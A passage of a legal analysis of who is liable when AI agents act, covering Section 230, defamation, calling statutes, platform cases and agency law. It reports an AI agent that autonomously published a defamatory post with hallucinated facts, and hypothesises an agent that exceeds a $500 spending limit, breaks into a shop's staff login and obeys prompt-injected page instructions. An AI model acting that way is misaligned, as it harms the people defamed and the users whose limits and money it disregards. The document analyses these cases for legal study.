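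The person who ran the AI agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the explanation. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The agent's file of standing instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone.

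No outsider can verify this story. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the AI agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

An accusation of prejudice is probably an opinion, and American defamation law requires a false statement of fact. But Shambaugh says the AI agent's posts also contained "obvious factual hallucinations". Suppose one of these damaged his reputation and he sued.

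### The host, the user and the provider

GitHub, the service through which the AI agent published, would have the easiest defense. Like the review site in the refund case, it passes all three parts of the *Barnes* test. The only complication is that the statute defines a content provider as a "person or entity", and an AI agent is neither in American law. GitHub would therefore have to show that a human or a company behind the software was at least partly responsible for the post. It would not need to know who, just as AOL did not know who had posted the advertisements about Zeran. If courts held that nobody was responsible, a literal reading of the statute would expose GitHub to liability, even though it was the only party that had no part in creating the post.

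A site whose own model wrote the post would have no such defense. When X's chatbot Grok replies to someone on X, the company that hosts the words also generated them, as Meta allegedly did in *Bouck*. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* raises a harder case, in which a company puts another firm's model on its own platform. The deployer could argue that the developer is the "other" content provider. The argument is reasonable if the deployer added nothing, but most deployers give the model instructions and documents, and a falsehood might come from either.

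Users have a surprisingly good argument that the statute protects them. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied its protection for users to a woman who had reposted someone else's article in online newsgroups. The customer in the refund case can say she is in the same position. Under the material-contribution test, her request, "get my money back from this shop", added nothing to the falsehood. Her name on the review may not change this, because in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) the Sixth Circuit refused to treat a website as the creator of a user's post merely because the site had adopted it.

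Her defense therefore gets stronger as her instructions get vaguer. A user who dictates the accusation, or asks for "a review saying they are crooks", is its creator. Rathbun's operator falls somewhere between that user and one who gives only vague instructions. The standing instructions encouraged a combative tone, but encouraging bluntness in general is different from asking for a particular lie about a particular person.

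There are two reasons to doubt that courts would go that far. First, Rosenthal passed on an article that someone else had written and could have been held liable for, whereas the customer's AI agent wrote something new while doing a task she had given it. Second, if a court attributed the AI agent's words to the customer, as it might attribute an employee's words to an employer, it would find that no "other" content provider had supplied them.

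The provider is in the worst position on this view. Its model composed the accusation, so the provider fails the third part of the *Barnes* test, and because the user's request was vague, the provider's share of the content is even larger. This removes Volokh's fear that the injured person could have nobody to sue, at least where one company supplies both the model and the product. Rathbun's operator ran OpenClaw, a free program for AI agents, on a virtual machine and switched among models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh would have to find out which model wrote the post before he knew which company to sue.

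### Who is at fault

Even if Section 230 does not apply, a plaintiff suing for defamation must also prove fault. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person must usually prove at least negligence. When the defendant is a company, Adams explains, a plaintiff who has to prove actual malice must show it in the people responsible for the publication. The plaintiff cannot rely on the model's state of mind, because legally it has none.

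That makes actual malice very hard to prove against the provider of an AI agent. Nobody at the company read the review before it appeared. Starbuck can argue that Google ignored his warnings, because its chatbot kept giving false answers to new people for weeks. But an AI agent may post an accusation just once, and the target learns of it too late to have warned anyone.

A negligence claim is more promising, and most small businesses can bring one. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) makes this point about Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company that is suing Google over an AI Overview. The company does not have to meet the standard for public figures, and it can point to contracts that customers ended. The shop in the refund case could argue that a careful provider would have programmed the harness to show the user any public post before sending it. Such a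 check would be easy to add, and the customer would probably have noticed that the post called the shop a fraud, which she had never done.

The provider would cite *Walters* in reply, but OpenAI's successful defense in that case fits AI agents badly. OpenAI had warned the journalist who read the false statement. Readers of the review see a customer's name and a complaint, with no warning and no sign that a model wrote it. ChatGPT's statement could also reach the public only through the journalist, and he checked it. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that someone libeled by a chatbot has a better chance of winning against a newspaper that repeats the error than against the chatbot's maker. An AI agent with a posting tool both writes the error and publishes it, with no editor involved.

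It is doubtful that the customer is at fault while she is out, because few people would expect a request for a refund to end in a public accusation. Rathbun's operator has much less excuse, having told the AI agent to publish often and to respond without asking first. In *Bouck*, Meta made a similar argument, that it could not have known about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg was unsympathetic, replying that Meta had chosen to use software for that job. According to the post on Eric Goldman's blog, he skipped the real problem of when a machine's processing counts as its owner's knowledge, and businesses now routinely let machines do such screening. That objection is fair as to knowledge, but negligence is easier to decide because it depends only on whether it was reasonable to delegate the job without a check.

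Once the customer comes home and reads the review, she knows it is untrue and can delete it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, someone who deliberately and unreasonably leaves up defamatory material on property under their control can be liable for it. Section 230 might still protect her, since *Zeran* rejected liability based on notice, but only if a court accepts that the accusation was never hers. The operator of MJ Rathbun kept the AI agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why.

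### Laws about the sending itself

Some statutes regulate the sending of a message, whether or not the message is true. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most artificial or prerecorded voice calls to mobile phones unless the person called has consented. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The recipient can sue for $500 per call, and up to three times that if the violation was willful or knowing. An AI agent that phones fifty shops to find a coffee machine could therefore create liability for large damages even if everything it says is true. Section 230 would probably not protect whoever made the calls, because the duty to get consent before dialing does not come from being a publisher.

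The harder problem is deciding who made the calls. The FCC considered a similar question in 2015 about apps that sent invitations by text message. It held that the maker of Glide was the sender, because the app automatically texted everyone in a user's contact list. For TextMe, it held that the user was the sender, because he had to choose the recipients and press the button. By that reasoning, a provider whose AI agent selects the recipients itself looks more like Glide's maker. The FCC's reading is less secure now, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts do not have to follow the agency's interpretation of the statute.

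The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 governs email whose main purpose is to advertise. It requires honest subject lines, a postal address and a working way to opt out. The act covers a deployer that uses an AI agent to find new buyers, but not the customer's complaints to the shop. Government agencies and internet access services enforce the act, and ordinary recipients cannot sue under it. The act exempts companies that merely carry a message automatically, if "another person has identified the recipients or provided the recipient addresses". An email service easily meets that condition when a user types in the addresses. The provider of an AI agent that searched the web and chose the recipients itself would have trouble showing that another person had identified them.

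## The view that protection ends where a transaction begins

The federal rules on automated calls and bulk email apply to the act of sending, regardless of the message's content. In online commerce, many judges have similarly concluded that Section 230 protects a company when it displays other people's listings but not when it takes a booking, moves money or sells goods. They reached that conclusion in disputes over Airbnb, Amazon and a car-sharing site, none of which involved an AI agent. Applying it to the refund case is therefore an argument by analogy, and the analogy is closest for the $2,600 order.

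### Bookings

In 2016 San Francisco made it a crime for a website to collect a fee for booking a short-term rental that the host had not registered with the city. Airbnb and its rival HomeAway argued that the law punished them for their hosts' listings. In *Airbnb v. San Francisco*, a federal trial judge refused to block the law while the suit went on, because it regulated the companies' own booking services. The companies then settled and agreed to comply with an amended version.

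Santa Monica's first ordinance was broader and forbade platforms even to advertise unauthorized rentals. In January 2017, after the San Francisco ruling, the city rewrote it. The new version did not regulate the content of listings, but it barred platforms from completing a booking for any property missing from the city's registry and required them to collect hotel taxes and report their bookings. Violators faced a fine of up to $500 and up to six months in jail.

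The companies argued that the ordinance would force them to compare every listing with the registry and take down listings that nobody could book. In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica*, Judge Nguyen (2019) rejected both arguments. She wrote that a court must look at "what the duty at issue actually requires", and specifically whether a company could obey only by monitoring third-party content. The companies had to check only incoming booking requests, which she called "distinct, internal, and nonpublic". She accepted that they would probably remove the unbookable listings, but as a business decision that the ordinance did not require.

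Nguyen also refused to extend Section 230 to every claim that would not exist without someone else's content. The Ninth Circuit had already rejected that idea in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). Two men had used a modeling website to lure a woman to a fake audition, where they drugged and raped her. She alleged that the site's owner knew about the scheme and failed to warn her. The owner could have warned her without changing anything its users had posted, so Section 230 did not bar her claim.

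Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, asked the Ninth Circuit to rule for the platforms in *HomeAway* (*Brief of Chris Cox, Former Member of Congress*). In *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling* (2019), the law professor Eric Goldman found the outcome unsurprising after the San Francisco case but called the opinion's language "overexpansive".

The highest court in Massachusetts followed *HomeAway* in a case about rental cars. The Massachusetts Port Authority (Massport), which runs Logan Airport in Boston, makes rental companies work from a central location and collects more than $80 million a year in fees from them. Turo, a website where people rent out their own cars, refused to sign an agreement, but its hosts still met renters at the terminals 4,706 times in 2019, about half of Turo's business in Boston. Massport accused the hosts of trespassing and Turo of helping them.

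Justice Georges (2021), in *Massachusetts Port Authority vs. Turo Inc. & others*, gave two reasons why Section 230 did not protect Turo. First, Turo itself wrote the parts of its site that promoted the airport, including a search button for Logan and the slogan "Skip the rental counter". Second, it did much more than display listings, since it collected and passed on payments, required liability insurance, screened renters and offered roadside help. Georges relied on a federal ruling about Boston's rental ordinance, in which the court treated Airbnb as a "booking agent and payment processor" when it took a fee for an illegal rental.

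The court upheld an order barring Turo from doing business at Logan Airport without permission, but narrowed it to comply with Section 230. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Massachusetts Supreme Court issues confusing decision on Section 230* calls the reasoning "hard to parse". Goldman (2021), in *Massachusetts Supreme Court Says Turo Doesn't Qualify for Section 230…Sometimes…*, makes a more practical objection. If Turo may list a car at Logan but not rent it out there, it must monitor its listings to know which bookings to refuse, and customers may complain that it advertises cars they cannot rent there.

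Goldman is right about how companies would behave. But many duties lead a company to look at its listings, including the duty to pay tax on what it earns from them. If protection applied whenever a duty had that effect, an online travel agent could ignore rules that bind a travel agent with a shopfront.

### Goods

Airbnb does not own the rooms that guests book through its site. Amazon is harder to classify because it often stores, packs and ships goods that other merchants sell through its site.

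In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a headlamp bought on Amazon from another merchant caught fire and damaged a house in Maryland. The homeowners' insurer sued Amazon for selling a defective product. The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, held that Section 230 was no defense because the insurer was suing Amazon as the seller of the lamp, not as the publisher of its listing. Amazon still won, because Maryland law required a seller to have held title to the goods and Amazon never had.

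In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), the California Court of Appeal went further and held that Amazon could be strictly liable, like a shop, for a laptop battery that another merchant sold on its site. The battery exploded months after Angela Bolger bought it and burned her badly. The merchant had used an invented name, and Amazon had stored the battery, charged Bolger for it and shipped it in an Amazon box. Section 230 did not protect Amazon because Bolger's claim depended on Amazon's role in getting the battery to her, not on anything in the listing.

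*Online Retailers' Losing Streak Shows Evolving Liability Trend* (Sheridan, Brooks and Schwartz, 2021) dates the shift in the courts' attitude to July 2019, when the Third Circuit decided *Oberdorf v. Amazon*. A dog collar had broken, and the leash sprang back and blinded Heather Oberdorf in one eye. The judges let her sue Amazon for selling a defective collar, but held that Section 230 barred her claim that Amazon should have added a warning to the listing, because that would have meant editing the merchant's words. The full court then set the decision aside to rehear the case, which settled before Pennsylvania's highest court could advise on state law. *Oberdorf* is therefore not a precedent, though it shows how Section 230 can bar one claim arising from a purchase while allowing another.

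These cases offer only limited help to someone suing the provider of a shopping agent. They support the argument that a sale is not a publication. But if the replacement coffee machine caught fire, the provider could argue that it had never owned, stored or shipped the machine. It might then win the case even without a publisher's legal protection, as the defendant did in *Erie*.

### *United States v. eBay*

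The main authority against this view comes from a federal trial court in Brooklyn. In September 2023 the Justice Department, acting for the Environmental Protection Agency, sued eBay over products that other people had listed on its site. The department counted at least 343,011 devices for disabling vehicle emission controls, at least 23,000 illegal pesticides, and 5,614 paint strippers containing methylene chloride, a solvent that federal rules restrict. It alleged that eBay did much more than host the listings, because eBay also helped sellers draft them, promoted them, limited direct contact between buyers and sellers, took the payment and a fee, settled disputes and guaranteed shipment.

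Judge Merchant (2024) dismissed all of *United States v. eBay Inc*, most of it before she reached Section 230. She held that to "sell" a product under the clean-air and pesticide laws, a company must hold title to it or possess it, and eBay did neither. But the toxic-substances law also covers anyone who introduces a product into commerce, and she found that the government had plausibly accused eBay of doing that with the paint strippers.

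Section 230 alone defeated the paint-stripper claim. Judge Merchant agreed with eBay that the government would have had no case if eBay had removed the listings. Payment software and "neutral, automatic email prompts and messages" contributed nothing to what made the products illegal. A provider of AI agents could make the same argument, since its payment tool works the same way whether a purchase is good or bad.

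However, Merchant's reasoning has a gap. As EPIC (2023) argued in an earlier brief about casino-style apps, a tool's neutrality helps a court decide who created the illegal information, but it does not show whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher. HomeAway's booking system was just as neutral, handling registered and unregistered homes alike, but the Ninth Circuit let Santa Monica regulate what the system did.

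A better defense of the result is that eBay would have had to study what sellers wrote to learn which paint strippers contained the solvent. It had no list to check, whereas Santa Monica kept a registry that let a platform check a booking without reading the host's description. The EPA had, however, named specific pesticides in a 2020 order, and 20 of them were still available on the site a year later. eBay could have refused payment for those by name, but the pesticide claim had already failed because eBay was not a seller.

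No appeals court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind other courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Moves for Voluntary Dismissal of Its Appeal* (2025) reports that the government appealed in November 2024, under President Biden, and asked to drop the appeal in April 2025. Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025) confirms that the dismissal stands.

In August 2025 the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Merchant's court, ruled for the government in a similar case, *United States v. EZ Lynk*. EZ Lynk sold a device and ran an online store that let drivers install software in their vehicles, including software that turned off emission controls. A trial court had dismissed the government's suit, holding that Section 230 protected EZ Lynk. Judge Lynch revived it because EZ Lynk had allegedly worked with two makers of the illegal software before launch and helped drivers install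 it.

*EZ Lynk* does not overrule *eBay*, because nobody accused eBay of developing products with its sellers. Lynch also assumed without deciding that software counts as "information" and that the suit treated EZ Lynk as a publisher. The Second Circuit may have to settle both points before ruling on how Section 230 applies to an AI agent's purchases.

Two months before the *eBay* decision, the Consumer Product Safety Commission took a stricter view of Amazon, ruling that it had "distributed" more than 400,000 hazardous items for other merchants. Goldman discusses this ruling in *eBay Isn't Liable for Merchants' Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws*. He thinks the two rulings may be consistent because Amazon had the goods in its warehouses and eBay did not. On that reading, physical possession matters more than payment processing, which is a reason for caution about applying the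 goods cases to software that only makes payments.

### The duty-based test

In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit turned the reasoning in *HomeAway* into a general method. People who had lost money to scam advertisements on Facebook sued Meta, and for each claim the court asked where the duty came from and what it would require Meta to do. Section 230 bars a claim if the duty comes from the company's status as a publisher, or if the company could meet it only by monitoring other people's content. The claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition failed because Meta would have had to screen advertisements. The contract claims survived because Meta had allegedly promised in its own terms to act against scams.

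*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the best-known case in which a design claim passed the test. Snapchat had a "Speed Filter" that displayed a user's current speed on a photo or video. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash said the filter had encouraged the boys to drive dangerously. The Ninth Circuit let the suit go ahead because Snap could have removed or changed the filter without altering users' posts, and because the duty to design a reasonably safe product also applies to companies that publish nothing.

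Many plaintiffs have since framed their complaints as design claims, with mixed results. Rosen's *Section 230 Under Fire* contrasts Snap with Grindr, a dating app. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a plaintiff who had been sexually exploited as a minor said the app should have kept adults from contacting children. The Ninth Circuit held that this would require Grindr to monitor its users' communications. In *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019), the daughter of a shooting victim sued the classified gun advertising website where the killer found his weapon. Armslist had no part in the sale, but the daughter objected to search tools that made it easy to find private sellers, who do not run background checks. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred the claim because it concerned how the site presented other people's listings.

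Two rulings on short-term rentals, issued eleven days apart in 2025, show how much the wording of a law can matter. Clark County, Nevada, required platforms to verify listings before publishing them and to deactivate those that broke the rules. The county conceded that this imposed a duty to monitor, and a federal trial court held that Section 230 protected Airbnb. New Orleans required Airbnb to verify a host's registration before taking a booking and to check it again at least every 30 days. A court in Louisiana allowed this requirement because it regulated Airbnb's "conduct as a booking agent." Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, responded to the Louisiana ruling with "Oh come on." His impatience is understandable because Airbnb would do much the same checking under either law, but in New Orleans it could leave an unlawful listing up without penalty.

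### Instagram's design

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took a different approach in April 2026. Massachusetts had accused Meta of designing Instagram to make children use it compulsively, through frequent notifications, endless scrolling, posts that vanish after a day, and rewards at unpredictable times. Meta replied that deciding how, when and to whom to show posts is what publishers do, so any claim about those decisions treats it as a publisher. Justice Wendlandt acknowledged that some federal courts had read the statute that way.

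She preferred the common-law meaning of "publisher" from before 1996, which has two elements. The defendant must have passed information on to others, and the claim must blame the defendant for what the information said. A libel suit has both. The claim about Instagram's notifications lacked the second because the state blamed Meta for the way it drew children back to the app, regardless of what their friends had posted. Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026) notes that many courts disagree with this narrower reading. Meta asked the US Supreme Court in June for more time to seek review.

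Wendlandt's reading and the Ninth Circuit's test often lead to the same result, but the Ninth Circuit looks at what the company would have had to do, while Wendlandt looks at what caused the harm.

### The $2,600 order

If the woman sues the provider over the order, she relies on a duty to respect her $500 limit. That duty might come from the provider's promises about its product or from the ordinary duty to design a product with care, neither of which depends on the provider being a publisher.

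The provider could meet the duty by having the harness compare the total with the limit before sending an order, and consult the user if the total exceeded the limit. The seller's page would not change. The provider would be checking its own outgoing order, which is as internal and nonpublic as the booking requests in *HomeAway*. In that case, Nguyen rejected the argument a defender of the shield may make here, that the price came from the seller and there would have been no loss without the listing.

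One difference is that the woman's limit was part of an ordinary sentence, so the provider's software had to read her words to find it. Her words are also "information provided by another", but she gave them to the provider as an instruction, not for publication. The software read them to carry out that instruction, which AOL and Yahoo did not do with the posts on their boards.

Wendlandt's approach supports the same view. The seller's price was accurate, and the woman complains only that the AI agent paid it. *eBay* also supports the provider less than it first appears to. Merchant described a forum in which buyers and sellers could deal more efficiently, but the buyers still decided what to buy, whereas here the AI agent decided. Many scholars look to the law of principals and agents on the separate question of whether the woman must pay the second seller.

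Her claim would be harder to win if the second seller were a fraud and the machine never arrived. She would argue that a careful AI agent should have recognized the scam. The provider would cite *Calise* and reply that such a duty would require it to screen sellers' pages, as Meta would have had to screen advertisements. She could answer that Meta showed advertisements to people who decided for themselves, while the AI agent read the page and spent her money. An AI agent has to read listings to shop, so a duty to read them carefully would add less work than it would for Facebook. Her argument seems better, though a court that applies *Calise* literally might reject it.

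The staff login is easier to analyze because the first shop wants the provider to keep its product out of other people's computers, and the provider can do that without monitoring or removing anything anyone has published.

### Can a plaintiff plead around the line?

Everything an AI agent does, from placing an order to posting a review, passes through text. A provider can therefore describe almost any mistake as bad text that it failed to screen. Since a plaintiff can also describe almost any bad text as a product defect, the line between words and deeds may depend on which duty the plaintiff's lawyer pleads.

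The cases partly support this objection. Cecilia Barnes's negligence claim against Yahoo failed, but her claim based on its promise could proceed, though both concerned the same profiles. Heather Oberdorf could sue over the sale of the collar but not over the missing warning. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that people suing AI companies already prefer product claims because such claims avoid the protections for speech. It expects the boundary between a product's design and its user's conduct to blur further as AI agents become more autonomous.

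The reply begins with the word "treated" in subsection (c)(1), which requires a judge to examine how the claim treats the company. Being made of text has never been enough to earn protection. An Airbnb booking is also a message between computers, yet Nguyen classed it as conduct under both the First Amendment and Section 230. Judges also don't simply accept the plaintiff's label for a claim. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2018), a man whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send strangers to his home sued over defects in the app's design. A federal court in New York dismissed those claims because the harm came from the profiles.

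The reply works less well when an AI agent acts by speaking. Suppose the agent in the refund case had copied its accusation word for word from another customer's complaint. The shop could plead that the harness should have asked the woman before posting anything. The provider could meet that duty without monitoring anyone's content, so the claim might survive under the Ninth Circuit's test. But the shop's entire injury would come from what readers learned from a third party's words, which is the kind of harm Section 230 covers. Wendlandt's second element would bar the claim, because the shop would be blaming the provider for what the post said. Courts therefore need to ask what caused the harm as well as what the duty requires.

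Another hard case is a prompt injection attack in which hidden instructions on a web page trick an AI agent into spending its user's money. A stranger wrote the instructions, so a duty to detect them resembles a duty to filter third-party content. A careful plaintiff would plead that the harness should have asked for approval before any large payment, whatever the page contained. This pleading is legitimate because an approval step would have prevented the loss without requiring the provider to judge any web page. If the page had also deceived the plaintiff into approving the payment, she would have to argue that the provider should have caught the deception, and the shield might then apply.

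## The view that the law of principals and agents should decide

Losing a publisher's legal protection does not by itself make anyone liable. If a court decides that the $2,600 order was a purchase and not a publication, it must still decide whether the woman owes the second seller the money. Someone may also be liable for the review and the break-in. Courts have dealt with such questions for centuries in cases about employees, brokers and lawyers who acted for others. Many scholars and a few judges now look to the law of principals and agents for AI agents too, although several of the scholars would use it only as a guide.

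Judges made most of these rules case by case, and no single federal statute contains them. Lawyers usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary by a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. It is not binding, but courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative.

### How a legal agent binds a principal

Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which one person must put another's interests first. Besides the principal's control, agency requires both sides to consent. The principal must show that they want the legal agent to act, and the legal agent must accept. They don't have to sign anything or agree on a fee.

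A legal agent normally needs authority to commit the principal to a contract. Under section 2.01, legal agents have actual authority to take a step if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has told or shown them, that the principal wants them to take it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and asks for it to be delivered to an office about 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier, though rival carriers charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, because the manager stressed the deadline and did not say how to meet it, but that the answer would have been different if the manager had set a limit of $100.

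Apparent authority, under section 2.03, protects outsiders who cannot see such limits. Suppose a company makes someone its purchasing manager but privately forbids her to spend more than $10,000. A supplier who knows only her title can usually hold the company to an order for $15,000. The supplier's belief in her authority must be reasonable and traceable to something the company said or did, so her own claims about her authority are not enough. Desai and Riedl explain that if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely deal with a legal agent.

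Even a principal who gave no authority can be bound. Under the estoppel rule in section 2.05, people are liable to an outsider who justifiably relied on the mistaken belief that a transaction was on their account, and who suffered a loss as a result, if they intentionally or carelessly caused that belief, or knew of it and did not take reasonable steps to correct it.

Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who later approves an unauthorized deal is bound as if the legal agent had had actual authority from the start. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. In her own *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, calls the doctrine useful in practice and "somewhat ragged" in theory.

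When the outsider does not know that there is a principal, Section 2.06 prevents the hidden principal from relying on private instructions that cut the legal agent's authority below what the outsider would reasonably have expected. The legal agent also becomes a party to the contract, because the outsider was counting on the legal agent to pay.

### When a principal pays for a wrong

Contracts are only half of the subject. A principal may also have to compensate someone whom the legal agent has injured, and sections 7.03 to 7.08 set out the grounds:

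- Principals are directly liable for wrongful conduct that they authorized or later ratified.
- They are directly liable for harm caused by their own carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the legal agent.
- They are directly liable if they owed the injured person a duty that they could not hand over to anyone else.
- Employers are vicariously liable for torts that their employees commit within the scope of employment.
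- Principals are vicariously liable for some torts, such as fraud and defamation, that a legal agent commits while appearing to speak or deal for them.

For the fourth ground, a legal agent counts as an employee under section 7.07, paid or not, if the principal is entitled to decide the "manner and means" of the work. A plumber usually decides how to do the job and is therefore an independent contractor, so a customer is not vicariously liable for the plumber's carelessness. An employee leaves the scope of employment by pursuing an independent course of conduct not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. Disobedience alone is not enough. A delivery driver who speeds against orders and hits a cyclist is still within the scope of employment, because the driver is making the employer's delivery.

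If the AI agent in the refund case were the woman's employee, she would probably be liable for the break-in, because it entered the staff system to find out about her refund. She would probably also be liable for the review if it was meant to pressure the shop. It would not matter that she was out and had done nothing careless. But she typed one sentence and left the manner and means to software the provider designed. In that respect she is more like the plumber's customer, and the provider is more like the employer.

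### Loyalty and care

Legal agents also owe duties to the principal. Section 8.01 requires them to act loyally in everything connected with the relationship. More specific rules forbid them to take benefits from third parties in connection with the principal's business, to act for the other side of a deal, to compete with the principal, or to use the principal's confidential information for their own ends. Under section 8.08, they must act with the care, competence and diligence of others who do similar work. They must also stay within their actual authority and follow lawful instructions.

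For shopping, the ban on outside benefits could matter most. Suppose the provider had earned a commission from the second seller on the $2,600 machine. If the provider was the woman's legal agent, she could demand the commission, even if the machine was worth its price, unless she had agreed to the arrangement after learning the material facts. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) notes that no rule requires developers and deployers to disclose such conflicts, and proposes that they owe a duty of loyalty when their AI agents serve consumers.

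### The program as an instrument

All these rules assume that the actor is a person. Under a comment to section 1.04, a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent. Kolt (2026) quotes the comment in *Governing AI Agents*: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, applies the same rule to a program that serves as a go-between.

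The comment may not settle the question. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, points out that its phrase "at present" leaves room for change, and that the drafters cited only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship that disagreed. He still sees an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents.

Without a legal agent, users may find it harder to get out of a contract, though they might expect the opposite because there is no principal to hold liable. DeMott once compared automated agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If someone orders ten chairs by fax when she meant to order one, she cannot tell the seller that the fax machine exceeded its authority. The order is hers, and she must find another way out of it. If a human legal agent had placed the order, she could at least argue that the agent exceeded his authority and that the seller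 had no good reason to believe he was authorized.

Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, makes a similar point about liability in general. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law stops making the user liable just when the software goes beyond the user's control. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest treating agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for applying agency law as software becomes more autonomous. That proposal could be awkward for sellers, because users would gain the defense that the agent lacked authority just as AI agents became more likely to depart from their instructions.

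Users fare better under the instrument rule when the claim is for a tort. Vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and a program has no legal duties to breach. The injured person must then show that the user was at fault, or that the wrong requires no fault. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is not automatically liable for the crash, although the car is plainly an instrument. Treating the AI agent as an instrument may therefore leave the woman worse off over the order but better off over the review and the break-in.

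### Electronic agents in contract statutes

Legislatures have already dealt with part of the problem for contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to initiate an action, or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. Despite the name, the official comment calls it a tool and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that might learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves, and left courts free to interpret the definition to take such programs into account.

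Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The woman therefore cannot escape the order merely because no human at either end looked at it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the comment includes acts done through an electronic agent. But section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also applies in New York, prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and a court has to find the rule of attribution elsewhere.

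Section 10 of UETA also lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the result if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly notify the other side, return or destroy anything received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The rule was written for a person who types 11 when she means 1. It does not fit a buyer whose own software made the error. The official comment treats that as a system error and leaves it mainly to the ordinary law of mistake. Many online shops also show a final page where the buyer can check the total before confirming, so the shop has offered a chance to correct the error even if an AI agent clicks through the page.

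Under the law of mistake, a buyer can sometimes cancel a deal if only the buyer was mistaken about something basic to it. In most American states, the buyer must show that the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The buyer must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake. If a computer makes the sale, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the seller's.

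Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded by algorithm. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems left almost no offers on the market, and the exchange's software began buying Ether for customers whose loans it was closing out. B2C2's program lacked market data, so it used a fallback price and sold Ether at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it.

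The majority ruled for B2C2 on the contract. The programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the judges considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the trades. They found that he had not set the price to exploit anyone's mistake. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have allowed the reversal.

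The majority's approach does not fit AI agents well, because a language model can respond differently to the same request and no programmer chose the response it gives. The trial judge in *Quoine* had left open the case of a computer that might be said to have a mind of its own. Mance's test does not depend on what a programmer intended, so courts could apply it to a language model more easily.

### The $2,600 order under each set of rules

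Suppose first that a court treats the AI agent as a human legal agent. The agent had no actual authority to spend $2,600, because the woman had said $500. Apparent authority is harder to judge. The seller received an order with her name, address and card, and probably did not know that anyone was acting for her. If so, it could hardly have believed that an intermediary had authority. Section 2.06 does not quite fit either, because the seller knew about the woman but not about the AI agent.

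Estoppel suits the facts better. The seller believed the order was made on the woman's behalf, and it may have shipped the machine because of that belief. She would then be liable if she had carelessly caused the belief, for instance by connecting a card without setting a spending cap that the product offered. The argument would be weak if the seller had not yet shipped anything, because it would have lost little. She could also become liable if she learned what had happened and kept the machine.

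If none of these rules bound her, the seller would normally have a claim against the legal agent, because people who claim to contract for a principal implicitly promise that they have the power to do so. Software has no money to pay damages when that promise is broken, so the seller could claim only against the provider, and only if a court were willing to put the provider in the legal agent's place.

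The result changes if the AI agent is an instrument. The order then counts as the woman's own, and her $500 limit is a private intention that she did not communicate to the seller. UETA probably leads to the same result, because the contract is valid without human review and section 9 attributes her tool's act to her. The statute does not settle the harder question of whether a program on the provider's servers is her tool.

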